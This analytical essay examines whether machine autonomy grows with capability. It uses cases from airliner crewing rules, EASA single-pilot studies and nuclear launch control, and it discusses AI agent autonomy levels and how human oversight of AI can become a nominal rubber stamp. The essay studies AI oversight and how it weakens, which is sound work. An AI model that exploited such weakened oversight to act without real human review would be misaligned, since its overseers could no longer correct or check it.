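# Fields where machines stayed under human authority as they grew more capable

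## What would it mean for a machine's autonomy to be capped?

Airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, given the right equipment on board and on the ground, but they still carry two pilots. Missile-warning computers and prescribing software have also improved, and a person still decides whether to launch a missile or prescribe a drug. Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence assume that people give machines more freedom to act as the machines become more capable, but if aviation is a real exception, this is at most a tendency.

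Whether it is a real exception depends on the meaning of some words that people tend to confuse. "Autonomous" is the most confusing, because people use it both for what a machine can do by itself and for what it is allowed to do.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do, and how reliably, when people let it try. Autonomy is how much the system may do without a human approving or directing each step. A system can have much more of one than the other. A thermostat has very little capability but almost complete autonomy over the boiler. A landing system that can handle thick fog is quite capable, but it doesn't have much autonomy if the rules require a pilot to watch it throughout, ready to take over.

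Legal authority, meaning who has the legal right to make a decision and who answers for it afterwards, is another separate matter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on AI companies handing their own research over to AI systems, distinguishes authority from capability. It counts the handover as complete only when the systems have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions, with no human involved.

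A cap is a limit on a machine's autonomy, set by law, liability, professional practice or custom, that stays in place as the machine grows more capable. Nearly every new machine starts out under supervision. If its owners drop the supervision once the machine has proved itself, that was a trial period rather than a cap.

A machine can also gain autonomy while a human keeps authority over it. If a doctor signs every prescription a program proposes without reading it, the doctor has the authority and the liability, but the program is in effect prescribing. This is a nominal cap, which exists on paper while the human accepts almost everything the machine proposes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how this happens unintentionally. People's attention fades when they monitor a reliable system for a long time, and they come to trust its output even against contrary evidence, until oversight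 is a formality.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many of the common terms for the human's role come from debates about weapons. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without human approval or supervision.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the Pentagon's definitions of three kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A supervised weapon lets operators monitor and halt an engagement. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication.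 Some missiles that guide themselves to the target still count as semi-autonomous, or "in the loop", because a human picked the target.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop using these terms, partly because whether someone is in or on the loop depends on which process is being described. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver, who steers and switches the system on, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping speed and distance. Similarly, an aircraft's autopilot makes many small control movements that no pilot approves, while the captain still decides whether to divert to another airport. Saying that humans stayed in the loop therefore means little without specifying which decision is meant.

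DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the human contributes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) similarly warns lawmakers against putting a person in a process without choosing which of many possible roles that person should play.

### Five levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a finer scale for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for taking actions such as running code or sending messages. The scale sorts agents by the role that remains for the user.

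| Level | User's role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Devin, a programming agent |
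| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off | The AI Scientist, a system that automates research |

The examples reflect the products as they stood in June 2025, so current versions may belong at different levels. Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator is not an operator-level agent. The top level is less extreme than it sounds, because a user who can watch and press an off-switch would be on the loop by the Pentagon's definition, not out of it.

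To show that these levels are a matter of choice, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks it for help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At level 1, the user runs the search while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports on demand. At level 2, they split the work, with the agent reading reports and the user analysing the data. At level 3, the agent draws up the plan but keeps asking the user which literature to pursue. At level 4, it chooses the sources, datasets and report format, and stops only for things like a password or final approval of the format. At level 5, it hands over a finished report. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and that even a fairly weak agent can run unattended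 if the task is simple and well defined.

This seems right, and it shows that autonomy can stay fixed while capability changes. But the thought experiment has no bearing on whether developers and their customers will choose to keep it fixed. Autonomy and capability are also harder to separate in measurement than in principle. The test that Feng and colleagues propose starts an agent on a task with no human help, then adds help in stages until the agent reaches a set success rate. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. An agent might need help because its designers made it stop and ask, or because it was not good enough to finish alone, and the test would score both cases the same.

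They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level at which a given agent may operate. A new tool or setting would void the certificate, and the developer would have to get another. This could work as a cap only if the permitted level did not gradually rise with each renewal. Even then, a level 4 agent whose user approves every request carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

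### The coupling claim

Some serious researchers defend the coupling claim, the view that autonomy rises with capability. Morris and colleagues proposed a ranked set of levels for general-purpose AI in 2023, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports their suggestion that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they become more capable. The claim has at least three versions, some stronger than others, and they need different evidence.

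The claim that autonomy follows capability has three forms. In the strong form, once a machine can do a job, people in every field let it do the job alone. In the weak form, this tends to happen, with exceptions. In the delayed form, people hold back for some years, perhaps many, before letting the machine work alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that users give its models less latitude than the models can handle. This is some evidence of a lag, but it is a company's reading of data on its own products, and it shows a gap at one moment without showing that the gap will close.

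Why expect autonomy to follow at all? Part of the answer is the price of human review. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review, delay included. Review pays for itself as long as

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If a machine makes one error in every hundred proposals, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each missed error costs $10,000, then each review saves $50 on average. If the machine improves to one error in ten thousand proposals, the same review saves an average of 50 cents.

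Meanwhile *q* probably falls too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old finding about automation: the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a human to step in reliably. The paper also argues that overseeing wears down the abilities it requires.

And *c* goes up, because a fast machine spends more of its time waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes a report by Anthropic that Claude sessions consist of around 80% idle waiting for human input. Take a ten-hour session on those terms, with eight hours of waiting and two of work. Doubling the machine's speed saves one hour. Removing the human saves eight. After the doubling, the human accounts for eight hours out of nine, so the case for removing the human has become stronger. (Not all of that waiting is review, of course. Some of it is presumably people being at lunch.)

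*L*, the cost of a missed error, is the only term that does not shrink as capability grows. If a missed error costs a billion dollars, the review that was worth 50 cents is worth $50,000. On this reasoning, the pressure to remove the human should be weakest where a single mistake is catastrophic. The calculation does not apply where the law requires a human regardless of cost.

Competition adds to the pressure. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggested that companies run by AI systems could operate a lot faster than companies run by people, and that the same might apply to militaries and governments. A firm that kept its human reviewers would then lose ground to one that did not. Military officials already reason this way. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, telling a Senate committee in 2020 that the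 armed forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" in order to act at "the speed of relevance". The argument assumes that rivals are free to drop human review, and a rule that bound all of them equally would remove the advantage of doing so.

Trust also grows with use. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

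### Mindell's objection

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), the historian and engineer David Mindell argues that people and machines work more closely together as automation matures. He draws on decades of robotics in the deep sea, the air and space, including his own work on undersea vehicles. He reports that people add human approvals and interventions as robots get closer to human lives and expensive equipment. He rejects the belief that technology passes from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy, which he calls the myth of linear progress. As an example of this belief, he cites the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and the technology itself were "rapidly moving toward pushing humans out of the loop".

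Mindell's best case is probably Apollo. He told MIT News, in *Robots and us*, that the flights to the moon were at first expected to be fully automated, with the astronauts as passengers. In the end the astronauts handled many critical functions, including the landings, and the computer's sophistication was used to give them better control. Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated, which Mindell attributes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century* to the Soviets' less advanced computers. Undersea vehicles took a similar course. As communications improved, submersibles that could exchange even a little information with people on the surface became more useful than ones that worked alone. Mindell thinks designers should aim for "the perfect 5" on a ten-point scale of automation that goes back to the engineer Tom Sheridan.

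There are two reasons for caution about Mindell's thesis. The first is his record on cars. In 2015 he predicted that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful one, and expected such vehicles in niches like college campuses and military bases. By June 2025 Waymo was providing over 250,000 rides a week across several cities, its co-chief executive told The Michigan Engineer in *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025). The second is that part of the thesis is true by definition. Mindell writes that only a rock is truly autonomous, and that one can always find a "wrapper of human control" around any useful machine. By that standard, a car with nobody at the wheel is still under human control because people programmed it and chose where it may drive. His cases are real evidence on the more interesting question of who makes a particular decision at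 the time, but he selected them, and they come largely from settings where machines were expensive and mistakes were deadly.

His account also weakens the case for treating cockpits as an example of a cap. He told IEEE Spectrum that engineers had worked out some twenty years earlier how to make an aircraft take off, avoid weather and land by itself, but had barely begun to work out how to make it do so in crowded airspace and at a busy airport. If pilots stay because they do something the machine cannot, no rule is holding back a capable machine, and there is no cap for the coupling claim to explain.

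### What a counterexample has to pass

A field therefore has to pass three tests before it counts against the coupling claim.

A machine's autonomy is capped only if the machine could do the whole job, in the setting where people now do it, and about as well as they do. This condition is hard to test because capability includes reliability. The surest way to learn how often a machine fails at something rare and dangerous is to let it do the job many times, which a cap prevents.

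A machine's autonomy is capped when a human really keeps the decision. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that the cap exists in name only, since a reviewer who accepts 99 proposals in 100 may be reviewing a machine that is right 99 times in 100. The cap is real if the reviewer notices the wrong one and can refuse it without being overruled.

A machine's autonomy counts as capped only if the limit lasted while the machine grew more capable. If the machine did not improve for thirty years, the limit's survival doesn't show whether it would have lasted had the machine improved.

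One field that passes all three tests refutes the strong form of the claim, which allows no exceptions. A field with a nominal cap doesn't refute any form and, if anything, supports the claim, because autonomy increased while the law stayed the same. A field where the machine was never good enough is irrelevant to the claim.

The delayed form is harder to test. A cap that has held for forty years rules out any shorter lag in that field, but defenders can always propose a longer one, so the claim is testable only if they specify a length. The direction of change also matters. A limit that people have loosened step by step fits the delayed form even if part of it remains, whereas one that has stayed the same or tightened as the machines improved is much better evidence against it.

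A few exceptions don't refute the weak form of the claim. That would require counting outcomes across many fields, chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out and including those where humans lost authority over the decision. Aviation, nuclear launch and prescribing come up in this debate because humans kept that authority, so they are a poor sample for this count.

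## Why do airliners still carry two pilots?

In the late 1940s, a long-haul airliner commonly had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airliners now need only two pilots, although the longest flights carry extra ones so the crew can sleep in turns. The crew shrank for about forty years as the equipment improved, which the coupling claim predicts, and then stopped shrinking at two.

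### How three of the five left

Airlines dropped radio operators first, once voice radio was reliable enough for pilots to talk to controllers themselves. They dropped navigators in the 1960s and 1970s, when Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which tracks an aircraft's position from its accelerations, made star sightings over the ocean unnecessary.

Flight engineers, who managed the fuel, engines, electrical systems and cabin pressure from their own panel, stayed in the cockpit longer, partly because US regulations from 1948 required one on every airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds, however simple its systems were. In the mid-1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the proposed crew could handle the workload. Two new short-haul jets, the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737, passed with two pilots. The Air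 Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, still wanted a crew of three in the 737. United Airlines flew it with three for over a decade, although the cockpit had no engineer's panel.

The dispute over crew size reached its decisive point with a new generation of larger aircraft, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. In March 1981, with ALPA threatening a nationwide stoppage, President Reagan appointed a three-member task force on the issue, led by former FAA head John McLucas. The union agreed to accept its verdict. The task force reported that July that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. Boeing then converted about thirty 767s that it had begun building with three-person cockpits. By 1989 the 747-400 was carrying about 400 passengers across oceans without a flight engineer.

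The task force could settle the matter in four months because two-pilot jets had carried passengers since the mid-1960s, and their accident record was no worse than that of jets with three in the cockpit. No airline flies large jets with one pilot, so there is no comparable record for single-pilot flights today. The episode is also a reason to discount union warnings somewhat. ALPA had argued that safety depended on the third crew member, but accident rates kept falling after flight engineers disappeared, though many other things improved at the same time.

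The second pilot is harder to replace than the other three crew members were. A machine took over the navigator's task, for example, and after each of the three left, the cockpit still had two people who could land the aircraft. The second pilot checks the first one's decisions, shares the work when something breaks, and takes over if the first one collapses. Of these roles, only sharing the work resembles what earlier automation replaced.

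### What the aircraft can do alone

On a normal flight, the autopilot does most of the flying from shortly after take-off until the approach. Automatic landing dates from the 1960s. A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in June 1965, and in December 1968 the French Caravelle became the first airliner certified to land in very low visibility.

Pilots seldom use automatic landing. Patrick Smith, an airline pilot who writes about flying for the public, puts its share of landings at less than one per cent. The system handles thick fog very well but gusty weather less well, and its wind limits are stricter than a human pilot's. It needs precise radio beams from the ground, which controllers protect by spacing the traffic further apart. Pilots still have to set it up, watch it and abandon the landing if something looks wrong.

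Airbus has been trying to remove some of these restrictions. Between 2018 and 2020 it used cameras and image recognition to make an A350 taxi, take off and land without radio beams, in a project with more than 500 flights. Its Dragonfly project, announced in 2023, tested a system that would choose a diversion airport, fly there and land if the crew could not. Airbus then spent three years on Optimate, a trial of AI-assisted taxiing that ended after 500 hours on the tarmac (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*). None of these demonstrations shows how often the system would fail in airline service. In a review for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) describe automatic taxiing and take-off as still under research even for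 cockpits with two pilots.

Automation has gone further in small aircraft. The FAA approved Garmin's Autoland for a single-engine aircraft in 2020. A passenger can turn the system on with a button, or it can activate automatically. It then picks an airport, announces itself on the radio, lands and stops the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots aboard had oxygen masks on and chose to let the system complete the landing. It succeeded, but both pilots were conscious and ready to take over. An emergency system also has an easier task than an airline captain, because controllers clear other aircraft out of its way.

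### Three locks on the cockpit door

Even if a manufacturer built an airliner that one pilot could fly, several separate rules would keep an airline from flying it with only one.

An airliner needs a certificate that states its minimum crew, and an airline may not fly it with a smaller crew. American and European certification rules both require the manufacturer to show that the minimum crew can manage the workload. Rutten and colleagues list the functions that count toward that workload, including controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, monitoring the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

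Operating rules set a second minimum crew size, separate from the one in the aircraft's certificate. In the United States, 14 CFR 121.385 requires airlines to use at least two pilots, so even an airliner certified for one pilot would need two until the FAA changed that rule. The EU requires two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Rutten and colleagues explain the rule partly by the number of people at risk, since a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many as the small aircraft that one pilot may fly. The rule therefore reflects *L* in the earlier calculation, the loss from an error that nobody catches.

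International standards also make it hard for one country to allow single-pilot airliners on its own. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, sets minimum standards for commercial flying. These allow a lone pilot to fly at night or on instruments only in a propeller aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats and a maximum weight of 5,700 kilograms. A country can notify ICAO that it departs from a standard, but other countries can then refuse its flights. An airline that wanted to undercut its rivals with one-pilot crews would have to use them only on domestic routes or persuade every country on its network to accept them.

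Letting one pilot fly alone, even only during cruise, would need the approval of ICAO, the airlines and their pilots' unions, according to AviTrader (2023). The unions have no vote in the legal process, but they have contracts and can strike, as they nearly did in 1981.

These barriers to flying with fewer pilots remove much of the competitive pressure that pushes humans out of other processes. They also keep airlines from gathering the operating evidence a regulator would want before changing the two-pilot rule.

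### The European study

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to relax the two-pilot requirement, Travel Tomorrow reported. EASA then commissioned an EU-funded study from a consortium that included the Dutch and German aerospace centres. The researchers considered two kinds of reduced-crew operations. In "extended minimum-crew operations", both pilots take off and land, but one of them sleeps during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot does the whole flight. Each concept had to be shown to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

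In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assess the cruise-only concept by comparing how two pilots and a lone pilot would handle some 25 situations that a crew may face, from a routine radio call to a fire or a hijacking. They drew on the research literature, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They used an A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom, and an A350 simulator to test lone pilots in normal flight and during equipment failures. For the experiments, they assumed a solo shift of 150 minutes, counted from when the resting pilot left the cockpit until that pilot was awake, briefed and back.

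Pilot incapacitation was the most serious problem. When experimenters in 1971 had a pilot feign a subtle collapse, the colleague in the next seat took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match even that speed. Cameras and eye trackers may fail in bad light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Brain and heart sensors would be too intrusive for pilots to accept. Software that looks for illogical inputs has nothing to analyze during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every fifteen minutes, but they would sometimes come too late and might miss a pilot who was confused rather than unconscious. Cargo flights have no cabin crew, which weakens the argument that single-pilot flying should start with freight because fewer lives are at stake.

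Pilots very rarely collapse completely, but in the survey they reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. That figure is uncertain because the survey didn't define the term, the answers seem to include severe tiredness, and pilots who had seen an incapacitation may have been more likely to reply.

Fatigue makes the lone pilot's shift risky even without a medical event. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The arrangement would give the pilot in the bunk better rest but leave the other bored, strapped in and alone.

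A pilot who has just been woken may not be ready to take over, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. EASA's guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking control. But when something went wrong in the simulator, most participants found it hard to keep to a recovery period, and several called a fixed one unrealistic. A resting captain would probably find it especially hard to wait. A loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask.

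Almost all the pilots in the A350 experiment worried about losing cross-checking. One of them, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong diversion airport. The pilots discovered the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. A computer can check predictable steps such as a configuration or a calculation, but Rutten and colleagues knew of no system that could check every decision of this kind.

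A pilot flying alone may also need the toilet before the shift ends. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and the solo shift lasts two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait has to leave the aircraft to a colleague who may still be half asleep.

Some results favoured the concept. Pilots rated their workload during the solo segment as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted a solo segment. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so it did not test the hardest case, an emergency that begins while that pilot is asleep or out of the cockpit.

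Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" cannot currently be demonstrated, which is a weaker claim than that one pilot is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were designing to watch the pilot, support briefings and reduce the workload, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. EASA likewise presents the result as a conclusion about current cockpits. If opponents had been required to show that the change would cause accidents, it might well have been approved on the same evidence.

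Rutten and colleagues reviewed the literature on flying the whole flight with one pilot, but ran no experiments. They discuss several ways to replace the second pilot. A flight attendant with some training could step in, but would have to keep up flying skills. A pilot on the ground could help several aircraft, but the radio link would have to be secure and reliable, and that pilot could be just as bored as one in the cockpit. Assigning a separate ground pilot to each flight would not save the airline a salary.

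The remaining option is automation. According to the review, because the only pilot could collapse during take-off or landing, the aircraft would have to detect this almost at once and then fly, choose an airport and land by itself. The lone pilot would be there mainly to make decisions in situations that nobody foresaw. Going from two pilots to one therefore requires nearly the same machine as going from two to none, which helps to explain why crews stopped shrinking at two.

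### Ten minutes without a pilot

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 199 passengers when the captain went to the toilet. The first officer, now alone, had a seizure and lost consciousness. For about ten minutes, nobody was in command of the aircraft. Spanish accident investigators found that the first officer had touched some controls involuntarily, but the autopilot stayed on and held the aircraft steady.

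The captain came back and typed the normal door code five times without an answer. A flight attendant tried the cockpit telephone. The captain then entered the emergency code, which opens the door after a delay unless somebody inside refuses, and the first officer recovered enough to open it by hand before the delay ran out. The captain took over and landed in Madrid. The seizure came from a condition that earlier medical examinations had missed.

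Both supporters and opponents of single-pilot cruising can cite this case. The cruise-only concept would require the aircraft to detect a pilot's collapse, alert the resting pilot and stay stable until that pilot took over. The A321's automation kept the aircraft stable for about ten minutes, but it did not detect the seizure or alert anyone. The captain found out when trying to return to the cockpit, which a captain asleep in a bunk would not have been doing. With no second pilot on board, a safe landing would have depended on the first officer recovering well enough to fly, because the A321 has no system that chooses an airport and lands there without being instructed to.

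The locked cockpit door adds a danger unrelated to health, because one pilot can shut the other out. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked out the captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, but later relaxed the rule. EASA revised its advice in a May bulletin, *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), whose recommendations are not mandatory.

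A second pilot can take over if the other becomes incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989, in which this happened to airline pilots 51 times on scheduled flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 such events and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The two groups flew different aircraft, and the single-pilot aircraft had none of today's emergency systems, so the gap would probably be smaller now.

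### Who wants one pilot, and who does not

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in 2017 that aircraft with no pilots could save the industry more than $35 billion a year. Using one pilot instead of two for the whole flight would also save a substantial amount, but presumably less than half of that, since airlines would still pay the remaining pilot and would have to buy the automation.

Rutten and colleagues expect the cruise-only version to add costs for new equipment, procedures and training, and to bring no economic benefit while the limits on pilots' working hours stay the same. Those limits are why long flights carry three or four pilots. Andrea Boiardi of EASA said in 2023 that such crews could eventually fall to two if the concept proved safe, according to Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). Airlines would therefore save money only if regulators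 also agreed to count sleep during a colleague's solo shift as rest that extends the working day.

Airbus has presented the idea as a way to give crews more rest and flexibility. It told The Independent, in *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*, that new tools would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better during cruise. Its design goals, which Rutten and colleagues reproduce from a 2022 presentation, include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the cockpit, reducing errors and allowing a safe lavatory break. These are sensible responses to the hazards that the study found, but listing them as goals doesn't show that Airbus has met them.

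Pilots' unions call the plan a gamble with safety. ALPA and the international pilots' federation lead a campaign called "Safety Starts with 2", which the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined in December 2026. ITF's members had voted in 2024 to oppose any cut in crew requirements, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions' arguments closely match the European findings that two pilots check each other, share the workload and can take over from each other.

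The unions also openly want to protect jobs. ITF's campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, calls reduced crewing "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation". This interest does not make their safety argument wrong, but it does mean they would probably oppose one-pilot flying even if the evidence for it became good, as ALPA opposed two-person crews in the 1970s. The European study is better evidence because its researchers had no cockpit jobs at stake.

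Passengers seem to agree with the unions, though the evidence is limited. In a survey of about 8,000 people that UBS published with its savings estimate, 54% said they were unlikely to board an aircraft without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. Presumably fewer would object to flying with one pilot, and those who object in a survey may still fly if the ticket is cheaper.

EASA treated the subject as delicate. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the agency asked the researchers in 2023 to stop updating and promoting their website. The project also avoided LinkedIn and public conferences, and decided with EASA not to involve the wider research community. The project's consultation group included pilots' associations and manufacturers.

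### Where the rules stand in 2026

The timetable for reducing crews has slipped. In early 2023, solo flying in cruise was planned for 2027 at the earliest, and Boiardi called airliners with a single pilot by 2030 "absolutely not realistic". In January 2025 EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, published by afm.aero, reported that Airbus acknowledged the study's conclusions after its release. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, welcomed the "reality check" but warned that the motives behind the push remained. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected projects such as Dragonfly to stay at the research stage for years.

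EASA has not ruled out smaller crews. It now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload, and to use it first with two pilots. Any later reduction in crew size would depend on data from those flights, which would supply some of the missing evidence while the two-pilot rule stands. How many flights would be enough is hard to determine. The rule could turn out to be a very long trial period, which would fit the delayed form of the coupling claim.

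EASA is writing rules for AI across aviation. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) schedules them for 2027 and 2028. The plan bases them on guidance for the lower two of the agency's three levels of AI, in which the software assists people or works alongside them.

In the United States, FAA exemptions let suitably trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone for some forty years, although the aircraft's certificates required two pilots. The agency withdrew the exemptions in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with their conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

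These jets are certified under the same design rules as airliners, so they are about the closest thing to a trial fleet for one-pilot flying. According to the summary published with Godlewski's article, the accident rate with one pilot was twice the rate with two, and investigators found improper training and falsified records at training providers. Poor training may explain part of the difference in accidents, so the figures do not show how safe one well-trained pilot would be. The case is better evidence of how exemptions erode when nobody checks their conditions. The reversal may not last. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that within a month FAA head Bryan Bedford supported looking for another route to single-pilot approval, possibly through certified modifications to the aircraft.

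## Why do humans still decide on nuclear launch?

An uncaught error in nuclear launch can do more harm than one in any cockpit, so human review should be more valuable here than almost anywhere else. But review takes time, and a missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, while one fired from a submarine near the coast takes 10 to 15. Each minute an officer spends checking a warning leaves the president one less minute to decide. Since the 1950s, Washington and Moscow have both automated much of the work around the decision, but as far as outsiders can tell, both still leave the decision itself to people.

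### From the first warning to the launch order

An American president can order a nuclear strike at any time, without waiting for an attack. The table shows the longer sequence, in which the president gives the order in response to a warning of incoming missiles.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines within about a minute | Nothing yet |
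| Assessment | Computers estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land; ground radars pick them up some minutes later | Warning officers check the sensors and report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| Conference | Secure networks connect the participants | Commanders brief the president on the attack and the options |
| Decision | Nothing | The president chooses an option, or none, and proves his or her identity with a code |
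| Order | Networks carry a short encoded message to the forces | Officers write and send the message |
| Launch | The missile guides itself to its target, and nobody can recall it | Crews check the codes, unlock the missiles and turn their keys |

Assessing the attack and briefing the president take up the first several minutes, and launching the missiles before the warheads reach their silos takes a few more. Trevithick (2025) writes in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that the president would have tens of minutes at best to weigh the options, and perhaps much less. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, estimated about six minutes, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having only that long. An attack from a submarine close to Washington might leave almost no time.

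If the president does not answer, no missile is launched unless a successor takes over and gives the order. The Soviet and American schemes for automatic retaliation were meant to change that default.

The procedure does more to prevent a machine from launching nuclear weapons than to prevent a president from doing so. Nobody else has to agree to the president's order, not even the secretary of defense, although officers may refuse one that is plainly illegal.

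### Weapons that must always work, and never

Nuclear weapons have to work every time the president orders their use and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement tend to undermine the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who has not received the code.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the means to launch one. In the launch centre for Minuteman missiles, which the United States keeps in silos, two officers check the order and turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Coded locks, which President Kennedy ordered for American weapons in Europe in 1962, keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code that higher command holds.

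The armed services cared more about being able to launch when ordered than about preventing unauthorized launches, and some of them were slow to accept code locks. Blair wrote that Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no code lock controlled from outside the submarine until 1997.

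A good design can make both wrongful launches and failures to carry out a real order unlikely. Suppose that a launch crew has a one in a thousand chance of firing without an order, and a one in ten chance of failing to carry out a real one. If two crews both had to act, the chance of a wrongful launch would fall to one in a million, but a real order would fail almost one time in five. In the Minuteman force, five crews share control of each squadron, and any two can launch it. With the same made-up figures, the chance of a wrongful launch is about one in 100,000 and the chance that a real order fails is about one in 2,000. This assumes that the crews err independently, which they would not if all five received the same convincing but false order.

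A computer wired to the missiles would be very good at making sure they always launch when ordered. But the missiles must also never launch without a valid order, and a computer that fires because of a bad reading breaks that rule just as an officer who fires during a mental breakdown does. The locks guard against both. The limit on machines therefore grew out of a system that officials built mainly to restrain people.

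### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and at other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack, and decided within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system.

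On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the warning sensors showed nothing, so officers called off the alert. The fault came back three days later. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip that was putting 2s in place of zeros in routine test messages.

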